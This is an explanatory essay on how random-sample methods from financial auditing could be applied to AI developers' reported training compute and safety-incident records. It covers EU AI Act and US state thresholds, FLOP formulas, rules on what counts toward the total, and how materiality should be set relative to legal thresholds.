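# Auditing an AI developer's compute and incident records by random sample: what carries over from financial auditing

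## What developers must report and how auditors use samples

Developers of the largest AI models must report certain facts to governments, including how much computation they used to train a model and which serious safety incidents occurred. Regulators in the European Union and three US states rely on this information, and they mostly take the developer's word for it.

Financial auditors have long used sampling to deal with a similar problem. A large company may record millions of transactions a year, far more than any outsider could check, so auditors closely examine each item in a sample and use the result to judge the whole set of records. If they draw the sample at random, they can also calculate how likely they are to accept accounts that contain a serious error. Whether this would work for an AI developer's records depends on the details of the reporting laws and auditing rules.

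### Compute thresholds and incident deadlines

Developers measure training computation in FLOP, the number of floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

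The European Commission's text of *Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. The notification must include information showing that the model meets or will meet the condition. The provider must also keep technical documentation covering computational resources and energy consumption, and must provide it on request to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission.

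California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and use it for a different purpose. In Illinois's engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the number is part of the definition of a "frontier model". A company that trains one must publish a transparency report with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but the report does not have to include a FLOP total. The compute figure therefore helps determine whether the law applies to a model, but the developer calculates it privately. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar in scope and substance.

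A model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train requires a notification to the EU but is not a frontier model in any of the three states. If a developer calculates 9 × 10^25 FLOP for a model that actually took 1.1 × 10^26, the EU receives a notification containing the error, while the three states receive nothing about that model. State officials have no filing to question, so an auditor there would have to begin with the developer's internal calculation.

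The EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can follow voluntarily to show compliance, sets specific deadlines, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

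| Law | Compute threshold | Deadline for an incident report | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 2 August 2025 (fines from 2 August 2026) |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
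| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 operations | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2027 |

The laws define incidents differently, but under any definition a reporting deadline has no effect if nobody at the company recognises an event as an incident. In Illinois, for example, the 72-hour period begins when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred.

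### Who has to check

EU officials may check what a provider tells them, but they are not required to. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office "may" evaluate a model if the information it has requested is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including source code. This access is much more useful for learning how a model behaves than for learning how many chips ran for how many hours. To check compute use, the Office would have to use its separate power to demand documents.

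These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), and the Commission can back them with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A shortage of staff may limit enforcement more than the law does. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as smaller still. Sampling would suit such an office because it lets a few people reach a conclusion about a large number of records.

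California's SB 53 takes an approach known as "trust but verify". It leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims (Singer et al., *Trust but Verify*, 2026). Here too, officials can choose whether to verify. Illinois goes a little further by requiring its emergency management agency and its attorney general to review the incident reports that developers submit. But even a careful review of those reports can't show whether the developer's logs contain similar incidents that were never reported. Illinois is also the only one of the three states to require an outside audit, starting in 2028. That audit covers the developer's compliance with the rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports, but not its compute figure or incident count.

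So none of these laws requires anyone to check a developer's compute total or incident list against the underlying records. No developer, regulator or audit firm appears to have published a random-sample audit of either, though someone may have done one privately.

### How an audit sample works

Two standards contain most of the rules on sampling in financial audits. The first is *AS 2315*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates audits of companies listed in the United States. It dates from 1983, and an amendment to one of its paragraphs takes effect on 15 December 2026. The second is ISA 530, an international standard that many countries adopt with small changes. The British version is *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC).

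ISA 530 defines the population as the entire set of data from which the auditor selects a sample and about which the auditor wants to draw conclusions. These can be two different sets. The auditor might want to draw a conclusion about every computing job that contributed to a model, but has to select the sample from a list, perhaps an export from the developer's scheduling software, and some jobs may be missing from it. Statisticians call that list the sampling frame. In a company with good financial records, the population and the frame are nearly the same, so auditors can often treat them as one. The gap could be large for an AI developer, which may have run jobs on rented machines or on a cluster that another team manages.

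Sampling units are the individual items in the population. They can be documents, such as invoices, or units of money. An auditor who samples by money picks dollars at random and examines the invoice each one belongs to, so larger invoices are more likely to be examined. For compute records, the natural equivalents are the job and the chip-hour, meaning one AI chip available for one hour. For incidents, a unit might be one entry in the activity log, which records everything a model or system did.

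A misstatement is the difference between what a record says and what it should say under the rules. Auditors project the misstatements they find in a sample onto the whole population. In an example in AS 2315, an auditor examines every twentieth item in a population of 1,000, finds overstatements of $3,000 among those 50 items, and projects an overstatement of $60,000.

The same arithmetic works for FLOP. Suppose a developer declares 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a model, just under the EU threshold, and supports the figure with 1,000 job records. An auditor examines 50 records and finds that together they understate the computation by 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Multiplying by 20 gives a projected understatement of 6 × 10^23, which brings the best estimate of the true total to 1.01 × 10^25. The developer should probably have notified the Commission, though a different sample of 50 records would have given a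 somewhat different estimate.

That uncertainty is sampling risk, the chance that a sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than a check of every item would. The auditor may accept records that are materially wrong or reject records that are sound. Under both standards, the first error is more serious. A wrong rejection usually leads to more work, which ordinarily corrects the mistake, but after a wrong acceptance the auditor has no reason to look again.

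AS 2315 gives an example from the testing of internal controls, the procedures by which a company tries to prevent errors in its own records. If the auditor can tolerate failures in up to 5 percent of items and finds none in a sample of 60, then under the standard the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5 percent is acceptably low. If exactly 5 percent of a large set of items were bad, a random sample of 60 would contain no bad items with probability 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent. Two failures in the sample would be cause for concern, because a population with a 5 percent failure rate would produce two or fewer about 42 percent of the time.

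The required sample size barely depends on the size of the population. A sample of 60 tells an auditor about as much about ten million records as about ten thousand, which makes sampling attractive for an AI company's enormous logs. The error rate the auditor wants to rule out has a much larger effect. To rule out a rate of one bad record in 10,000 with the same confidence, an auditor would need to check about 30,000 records and find no errors. A compute total is usually still usable with a small share of bad records, but even a single incident missing from 10,000 log entries could be a serious one.

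These calculations hold only for random samples. Both standards also allow auditors to select items by judgement, which can be reasonable in an ordinary company audit, where the auditor has plenty of other evidence. But a regulator who wants to state the chance of having accepted a false figure needs to select items at random and use probability theory to evaluate the result.

The auditor can also draw a sound sample and miss what is wrong with the items in it. This is called non-sampling risk, and it includes choosing a check that cannot reveal the error and misreading the evidence. AS 2315 says that good planning and supervision can reduce this risk to a negligible level. That is plausible for an invoice, which the auditor can compare with a delivery note and a bank payment, but much less so for a record of AI training, where the auditor may have to judge whether a chip really ran at the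 speed that the developer's software logged. In the 60-item example, if the auditor recognises only half of the bad items, the chance of finding nothing when 5 percent are bad rises from 4.6 percent to about 22 percent. A larger sample can make up for this only if the auditor knows roughly how often the check fails, and it cannot help with a kind of error that the check never catches.

### The audit risk model

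Auditors rarely rely on a sample alone. They combine it with what they know about the company, using a formula called the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that a material error exists and the audit does not detect it. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls would fail to prevent or catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests would then miss it. AS 2315 splits detection risk into two factors, the chance that broad plausibility checks miss the error and the chance that the detailed examination of sampled items misses it.

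In one case from the standard's table, the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5 percent and sets inherent risk at its maximum of 1. The company's controls would miss half of all material errors, so control risk is 0.5. Plausibility checks would miss 30 percent of the errors that remain. The detailed sample may then have a risk of missing material errors of 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 33 percent. To rule out a 5 percent rate of bad records at that risk, the auditor needs 22 clean items. If the auditor could not rely on controls or plausibility checks, the sample's risk could be at most 5 percent, and the auditor would need 59 clean items.

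For an AI developer, the higher number is the safer starting point. An auditor can set control risk below its maximum only after testing the controls, and developers' systems for counting FLOP or classifying incidents have no long history of outside testing. Multiplying the risks also assumes that they are independent. This is reasonable for honest mistakes, but if managers want a compute figure to stay below a threshold, the people who produce the error may also run the controls that should catch it. Plausibility checks look like a more promising way to reduce the sample. An auditor could compare declared compute with the energy consumption in the EU technical documentation. If that comparison would catch half of all material errors, the sample could shrink from 59 records to 45.

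The model can also lead an auditor to test too little. If control risk is 10 percent and plausibility checks miss 30 percent of errors, the product is 3 percent. That is already below the 5 percent target, so the auditor may decide not to examine any individual records. Both inputs are judgements, and the PCAOB cautions that the model is not meant as a complete mathematical formula. If a regulator let a developer's auditor choose these numbers freely, the auditor might not sample any records.

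### Real items and missing items

An auditor can take an entry from the books and look for evidence of the event behind it. If the ledger shows a sale, for example, there should be an order, a delivery and a payment. This tests whether recorded items are real, but AS 2315 states that sampling recorded items cannot detect an understatement caused by omitted ones.

To find omissions, the auditor has to start instead from a source that would include the missing items. If a company may have left sales out of its books, the auditor samples shipping documents and checks whether each shipment appears as a sale. If it may have hidden debts, the auditor samples payments made after the end of the year and checks whether the company already owed the money at that point.

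This second direction matters most in auditing AI developers, because a developer that wants to avoid regulation has a motive to leave out computing jobs and incidents. A company that wants to impress investors has a motive to record sales that never happened, and checking the recorded sales will often expose this. But if a developer's incident register, the list of events it has classified as incidents, contains twelve entries, an auditor could confirm every detail of all twelve without learning whether there was a thirteenth. Choosing chip-hours at random from the declared total has the same flaw, because an omitted job adds no chip-hours to that total and so can't be selected.

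Under ISA 530, auditors must obtain evidence that the population they sample is complete. The underlying requirement comes from another standard, ISA 500. The international standard-setter, the IAASB, has proposed revisions to ISA 500 in *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*, with comments due by 15 December 2026. In a financial audit, the evidence often comes from outsiders such as banks, customers and suppliers, who keep their own records of the same transactions. For compute, a cloud provider or an electricity supplier might provide it. But a developer that owns its data centres may hold nearly all of the records itself.

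ISA 530 also requires the auditor to treat a selected item as a misstatement if the auditor cannot carry out the planned check on it or a suitable alternative. A developer therefore could not improve its result by losing the logs for an awkward job, provided that the job is still on the list from which the auditor selects. Records can also be lost by accident. According to act legal's summary of the Commission's reasoning on incident reports, the relevant information is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a provider learns of an incident. The Code of Practice accordingly requires signatories to keep their documentation for at least five years.

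The Code also requires signatories to monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a clear way to report incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). An auditor could draw a sample from these outside reports and check whether each incident appears in the company's incident register. This would test the register for omissions, but only among incidents that someone outside the company had noticed.

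## Fixing what the declared compute figure covers

An auditor can call a compute record wrong only if there is a rule for what it should contain. Financial auditors take their rules from accounting standards. The rules for counting training compute are much newer, and a computing job that counts toward the total under one rule may not count under another. The auditor and the developer should therefore agree on the rule before sampling begins. Otherwise the developer can answer an awkward finding by choosing a definition that makes the record correct.

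In the EU, the natural choice is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). They do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission does not seem to have amended them. Their page on its website still listed only the original text in May 2026, and *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) still gave the same threshold in October.

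### Two formulas

The Commission describes two methods and lets developers choose. The first works from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak achieved during training. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 50 percent utilisation, the training computation was 200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

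The second method works from the model's design. For large language models of the "dense" type, which use all their parameters on every piece of text, it comes down to:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, attributes the 6 to about two operations per parameter to run each token through the model and about four to adjust the parameters afterwards. Another of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. When a model only generates text, without learning from it, the 6 becomes a 2. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these P should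 include only the active ones.

The short formula ignores some smaller operations, but this rarely matters much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 percent less than a detailed count. Erben and colleagues found a larger gap between the two methods, a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models. A developer could therefore calculate 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP by one method, which is below the EU threshold, and 1.12 × 10^25 by the other, which is above it. The study recommends that developers report both figures and that regulators use an average. Its main text specifies the geometric mean, which in this case would give 9.5 × 10^24, but its annex specifies the harmonic mean, which would give 9.3 × 10^24.

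The hardware method suits a sampling audit better than the design formula, because the record of a single job can show its chips, hours and utilisation. The design formula gives one figure for a whole stage of training, which the auditor can use as a check. Erben and colleagues also prefer the hardware method for regulation, partly because it reveals less about how the developer built the model. They would let developers report averages instead of logs for each chip, since some hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips. An auditor could accept averages across the chips in one job, but would still need a separate record for each job to draw a sample.

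A chip's peak speed, H, depends on the number format, and 8-bit calculations typically run about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The Commission counts all operations equally regardless of format, so H has to be the peak for the format the job used.

Utilisation can also be measured with or without repeated work. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results (activations) and calculating them again later. The Commission leaves this repeated work out of the total. But if a developer recalculates all its activations, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of the six in the formula. Software that counts every operation would then show 53 percent utilisation when the correct value of U is 40 percent, and a developer who used that figure would overstate the total by a third.

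### What belongs in the total

The European Commission generally wants developers to count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training (the long first run on a large body of data), the fine-tuning that follows, and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material from another model or an earlier version of the same one. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the computation for all 100, because it needed all of them to select those 10. If a developer merges the weights (the parameter values) of several models, or starts from the weights of an existing one, the computation that produced those weights also counts.

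The Commission's list of exclusions is longer. Developers need not count evaluations or red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, because these only diagnose the model. They can leave out experiments whose only benefit was what staff learned from them, including failed attempts to generate synthetic data. In distillation, where a model learns from the outputs of a "parent" model, they can leave out the parent's training. They can also leave out the training of auxiliary models such as reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Finally, they need not count recomputed activations or the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

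The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, sets narrower rules than the Commission's. The Forum leaves out recomputation because it saves memory without making the model more capable, and discarded versions because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. The Commission largely agrees on both points. But the Forum does not list synthetic data among the things to count, and it accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent. If several variants of one base model exceed a threshold, the developer reports only the best of them in each period of, say, six months. The Forum argues that assessing every variant would be extremely expensive and add little information.

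Erben and colleagues also recommend leaving out most synthetic data, for better reasons. An auditor looking at a dataset can't easily tell which parts a model wrote, let alone which model. A rule that counts generation also treats a developer that generates its data differently from one that buys the same data from a supplier. But they make an exception for data that depends on the current state of the model in training. One of their examples is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the training step would capture about 0.2 percent of the compute.

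A wider rule than the Commission's would also count the training of parent and reward models. Without it, a developer could put most of its computation into a parent model, keep that model in-house, and release a smaller model that learned from it and stayed below the threshold. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives some support for this concern. Pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training computation when the EU drafted the AI Act, but developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and reward models, which can use a lot of computation and often go uncounted.

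The wider rule also has a serious problem, because any model that learned from a parent above the threshold would count as above it too, however small and weak it was. Erben and colleagues add that it is exceptionally difficult to measure how much an auxiliary model's computation improves the model that learns from it.

The table applies the three approaches to an invented project. The narrower column follows the Forum's rules and assumes that they exclude synthetic data, which they don't mention. All figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

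| Computation | Performed | Narrower | Commission | Wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Separate branch, merged into the model and trained further | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Private synthetic data, one sample in ten kept | 1.5 | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Parent model for distillation | 6.0 | – | – | 6.0 |
| Reward model | 0.2 | – | – | 0.2 |
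| Failed experiments | 1.2 | – | – | – |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | 0.3 | – | – | – |
| Recomputed activations | 1.4 | – | – | – |
| **Total** | **19.3** | **8.7** | **10.2** | **16.4** |

The chips performed 19.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but a developer could honestly declare less than half of that. This model passes the threshold under the Commission's rules only because they count the compute spent generating synthetic data, including the samples that were discarded. If the developer had to count only the tenth of the synthetic samples that it kept, the total would be 8.85 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

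The exclusion for public data may also leave a loophole. On a literal reading, the developer could reduce its total to 8.7 × 10^24 by publishing the synthetic dataset, without changing the model. The audit criteria could close this loophole by excluding only data that was already public by a set date, such as the day the developer first trained on it.

The Commission's treatment of discarded samples is also hard to reconcile with its treatment of failed experiments. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, keeps the best and deletes the other nine. It needed all ten to find the best one, just as it needed all 100 samples to find the best 10. But the nine deleted versions contributed no weights to the final model. The Forum would leave them out, and so would Erben and colleagues, but the Commission does not address this case directly. The deleted versions could account for a lot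 of compute, so the auditor should get a written answer before looking at any records.

### Which model a job belongs to

Even with a complete list of what counts, the auditor still has to match jobs to models. Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, then turns it into a chat version and a coding version, using another 2 × 10^24 on each. Counted separately, each version took 9 × 10^24. But the European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle. Read literally, this makes the two versions a single model with a total of 11 × 10^24, which is above the threshold. The general rule about capabilities supports counting them separately, because the work on the coding version contributed nothing to the chat version.

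If the developer later merges the two versions, the total is easier to determine. Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once and add the separate work on each version, which gives 11 × 10^24.

The answer also depends on who does the work. If a contractor fine-tunes the model on the developer's behalf, that compute counts toward the developer's total. According to the European Commission, an unrelated company that downloads and modifies the model becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the base model above, the threshold would be about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

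Some developers keep training a model after release, which makes its compute total harder to define because there may be no final run that completes it. The AI Act's recital on the subject refers to activities "prior to deployment", but the Commission asks developers in its guidelines to monitor the cumulative figure throughout the model's lifecycle. A model can therefore be below the threshold at release and cross it a year later.

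The start of the lifecycle is no clearer. Officially it is the large pre-training run, but a developer may have generated synthetic data for that run months earlier. The compute used to generate that data also counts, as does the compute used to produce any older weights the model started from.

Accountants have long had to decide which organisation and which period a transaction belongs to. A sale normally belongs to the period in which the seller delivers the goods, even if the customer pays in the next one. Group accounts combine a parent company with the subsidiaries it controls and cancel out the sales between them, so that the group does not count the same income twice.

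The rule about organisations carries over fairly well, since a developer could run jobs through a subsidiary as easily as it could book sales there. The rule about periods needs to change, because a computing job counts if the model used its output, regardless of when the job ran. An auditor who looked only at jobs from the months of the main training run could miss earlier ones that belong in the total.

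Compute rules depart further from accounting in how they treat shared work. When one machine makes two products, accountants divide its cost between them, and the shares add up to the whole. Compute rules don't divide the compute of a shared base model. If the chat and coding versions count as separate models, each carries the full 7 × 10^24 FLOP of the base, and their declared totals add up to 18 × 10^24, although the chips performed only 11 × 10^24. The auditor therefore can't check a cluster's records by adding up the declared figures for its models. A better record would list each job once, with its chip-hours, and note every model that used its output. The auditor could then check the list against the cluster's capacity and the notes against each declared figure.

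### A declared total of 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a developer declares 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP for a new model. The figure is below the EU threshold, so the developer records it in its technical documentation but does not notify the Commission. The developer had to make a first estimate before the large run began, and the Commission allows a 30 percent margin of error in estimates. The audit concerns the later figure, which the developer calculated after training, using the hardware method and the Commission's rules on what to count.

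The developer owns 20,000 chips and had them for the 90 days in which it says it did all the work on the model. That makes 20,000 × 90 × 24, or 43.2 million chip-hours. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second in the 16-bit format the developer used, about the same as Nvidia's H100. The developer reports an average utilisation of 40 percent, within the range of 20 to 60 percent that Erben and colleagues consider typical for language models.

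At that rate, one chip-hour produces 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600, or about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP. Dividing the declared total by this number gives about 5.62 million chip-hours, which is 13 percent of the chip-hours available. The declared run would have occupied the whole cluster for less than 12 days.

The developer declares the other 37.6 million chip-hours as other work or idle time. Some of the other work could be experiments, evaluations or training for unrelated models, which the developer may properly leave out. It could also include generating synthetic data or fine-tuning, which belong in the total if they were done for this model. At the same utilisation, the model would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 7.02 million chip-hours. The developer would therefore be wrong to conclude that the model is below the threshold if slightly more than 1.4 million of the remaining chip-hours, less than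 4 percent, had gone into it.

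## Setting the error that would matter

The developer that declared 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP would have different legal duties if it had left out 1.5 million chip-hours, but not if it had left out 10,000. The auditor has to decide where the boundary lies before drawing a sample, because a sample large enough to reveal a 25 percent error could easily miss one of 1 percent. Financial auditors call this boundary materiality. They usually set it for investors, who want to know roughly how large a profit was. A regulator with a legal threshold wants to know which side of it a model falls on, so the auditor has to calculate the boundary differently.

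### Percentages in financial audits

The international standard on materiality is ISA 320. Under the New Zealand External Reporting Board's current version, *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 320* (XRB, 2026), a misstatement is material if it could reasonably influence the economic decisions users make based on the accounts.

Auditors often start with a percentage of a benchmark. The standard's examples are 5 percent of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1 percent of total revenue or expenses for a non-profit organisation. A manufacturer with a pre-tax profit of $40 million would have a materiality of $2 million. If its profit varies widely from year to year, the auditor may use revenue instead, or the profit of a normal year.

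The auditor then sets a lower level for testing, called performance materiality, which might be $1.5 million for this manufacturer. The lower level allows for errors that are each below $2 million but together exceed it, such as two errors of $1.2 million, and for errors that the auditor may never find. The auditor can also set a separate, smaller limit for sensitive items such as managers' pay.

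How large an error matters depends on who uses the accounts. The FRC's *Determining materiality for small and medium-sized entities (SMEs)* gives the example of a small subsidiary in a large group. The main reader of its accounts is the parent company, which can tolerate a larger error than outside readers of a similar independent company's accounts could.

A percentage is only a starting point, however. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which sets out how staff at the US securities regulator interpret materiality, describes a company that has overstated its net income by 4 percent. The managers and the auditor call the error immaterial because it is below 5 percent. The SEC staff accept 5 percent as a first step but find no basis in law or the accounting literature for relying on it alone. The bulletin is not a formal rule. Experts who discussed it in 2024 saw no need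 to change it, according to Thomson Reuters' *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality* (2024).

The bulletin lists circumstances that can make a small error material. The error may turn a loss into a profit, hide a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, or increase managers' bonuses. It may also affect whether the company complies with regulations or the conditions of a loan. Suppose a bank requires a borrower to hold current assets worth at least twice its current liabilities. The borrower reports current assets of $202 million and current liabilities of $100 million, but it has overstated its inventory by $3 million. The error is only 1.5 percent of current assets, but it hides a breach of the loan's conditions.

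### The distance to the threshold

A compute threshold works like that loan condition. If the threshold is T and the developer declares D, the undercount that matters is

M = T − D

Any larger undercount means the true total is above the threshold. The table gives M for three declarations against the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It converts M into chip-hours at the rate from the running example, about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour. The last column shows how long the developer's 20,000 chips would take to do that much computation.

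| Declared (10^24 FLOP) | Undercount that matters (10^24 FLOP) | As a share of the declared total | Chip-hours | Time on the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 2.0 | 25% | 1,404,000 | 70 hours |
| 9.0 | 1.0 | 11% | 702,000 | 35 hours |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% | 70,000 | 3.5 hours |

A fixed 5 percent rule would be wrong in all three cases. For the declaration of 8.0, it would make an undercount of 0.4 material, although the corrected total of 8.4 would still be well below the threshold. For the declaration of 9.9, it would allow an undercount of up to 0.495, almost five times the amount needed to cross the threshold.

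As D approaches T, the tolerable error shrinks to zero and the required sample grows. Eventually the auditor might as well check every record, and even that may not establish whether the model is above the threshold. With the declaration of 9.9, the model would be above the threshold if average utilisation was 40.5 percent rather than the reported 40 percent, and an auditor would need very good measurements to tell those figures apart. With the declaration of 8.0, utilisation would have to be above 50 percent, which is much easier to rule out.

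Declaring a lower D gives a developer a larger M, but also more to hide. If the true total is 10.5 × 10^24, a declaration of 8.0 hides 2.5 and the tolerable error is 2.0. A declaration of 6.0 hides 4.5 and the tolerable error is 4.0. The undercount exceeds M whenever the true total is above the threshold.

Other parts of the financial method need little change, and the auditor still needs a working level below M. With M at 2.0, the auditor might test the recorded jobs against a limit of 1.5 and keep the other 0.5 for jobs that the developer left off the list. The auditor should also follow ISA 320 and revise materiality if new information would have led to a different amount. If the developer finds a mistake during the audit and corrects its declaration from 8.0 to 8.6, M falls from 2.0 to 1.4, and the original sample may be too small.

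SEC staff tell companies to consider misstatements both separately and together. For a compute threshold, the combined effect matters most, because the law applies to the sum. If one job record is too high by 10^22 FLOP and another is too low by the same amount, the errors cancel out and do not affect the model's classification, though they may still be a sign of poor record-keeping.

### The Commission's 30 percent margin

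The EU's rules on estimating compute are too loose for this calculation. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer may use any method if, in its "best judgement", the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported estimate. The Commission mentions estimates made before training ends as one reason for the margin, but does not limit the margin to them.

For a declared total of 8.0 × 10^24, the margin is 2.4 × 10^24, so the true total could be as high as 10.4 × 10^24. The threshold is only 25 percent above the declared total, so an estimate can follow the guidelines even when the model is above the threshold. This is possible for any declaration above about 7.7 × 10^24. Conversely, a model with a declared total of up to about 14.3 × 10^24 could be below the threshold.

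Suppose the auditor finds that the true total is 10.2 × 10^24. The error is 27.5 percent of the declared 8.0 × 10^24, so the developer may have estimated its compute properly under the guidelines. But the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk depends on the computation used for training, and the guidelines can't change the Act. The auditor should report both the size of the error, which affects whether the developer deserves blame, and the true total, which affects which duties apply to the model.

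There is a reasonable argument for using the 30 percent margin as the audit's materiality level for a compute forecast made before training, but it is much weaker for the total calculated afterwards. SAB 99 quotes a US accounting principle under which the tolerable error may increase when an item is hard to measure. A company can calculate its unpaid bills more accurately than the likely cost of a lawsuit, so an error that matters in the bills may be trivial in the lawsuit estimate. A compute forecast is also hard to make accurately, but once training is over, the developer can calculate the total more accurately from its logs of each job.

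A wide margin is also open to abuse. The SEC staff believe that investors would object if managers routinely misstated earnings by just less than some percentage limit. A developer could similarly choose the lowest plausible values for utilisation, chip-hours and synthetic data. Each choice might be defensible, but the total would hardly be the developer's best judgement. The Commission expects developers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, so the auditor can check whether most of the choices shift the total in the same direction.

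If the documents support a narrower margin, the auditor should use it. If a developer can justify an uncertainty of 10 percent around 8.0 × 10^24, its plausible maximum is 8.8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. If it can justify only 30 percent, the maximum rises to 10.4 × 10^24, and the model may be above the threshold.

Erben and colleagues report that the hardware method and the design formula can differ by even more, up to a factor of 2, which makes it hard to treat a discrepancy as evidence of fraud. They suggest that only a gap of more than tenfold is implausible enough to count as evidence of non-compliance in itself. If a developer declared a total of 8.0 × 10^24, a second estimate could therefore reach 8.0 × 10^25, eight times the EU threshold, without counting as such evidence.

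So the tenfold test can catch only crude false reporting. Erben and colleagues would also compare the estimates with other information from the developer, and regulators could ask for the inputs behind each figure. An auditor should ask for them long before the gap reaches tenfold, because in the running example a second estimate only 25 percent higher than the first would already reach the threshold.

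### Developers far above every threshold

Setting materiality by the distance to the next threshold gives strange results for the largest models. If a developer declares 3 × 10^25 FLOP for a model, the model is already above the EU threshold, and the next threshold is 10^26 FLOP, in the three US states. An undercount would be material only if it reached 7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the declared total. If the developer declares 5 × 10^26 FLOP, there is no higher threshold, so no undercount could be material under this rule.

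The figure is still useful because the Commission may need to update the threshold as technology develops, and for this it needs to know how much computation the largest models take. Erben and colleagues discuss keeping the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, though they prefer another option. Suppose the largest run is declared as 5 × 10^26 FLOP but took 6.5 × 10^26. The threshold would be 5 × 10^25 when it should be 6.5 × 10^25, and another company's model at 6 × 10^25 would face duties that were not meant for it.

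Errors of this size also distort forecasts. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so a developer that understates its total by half appears to be about six months behind its real position.

Public-sector accounting has a useful definition of materiality for these cases, because the readers of public-sector accounts are often legislators and regulators rather than investors. The Accountant's *IPSASB issues draft guidance on materiality judgements* describes guidance from the international standard-setter for these accounts, under which information is material if omitting or misstating it could influence decisions or affect how people hold the organisation to account. A developer far above every threshold still has to account for itself, and a badly wrong compute figure gives the regulator reason to doubt its other reports.

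A percentage therefore makes more sense for these developers than for those near the line. The Commission's 30 percent is a natural choice because the guidelines already require that accuracy. The auditor should make an exception for deliberate errors. SEC staff warn companies not to assume that small intentional misstatements are immaterial, partly because managers presumably make them believing that someone will care about the result.

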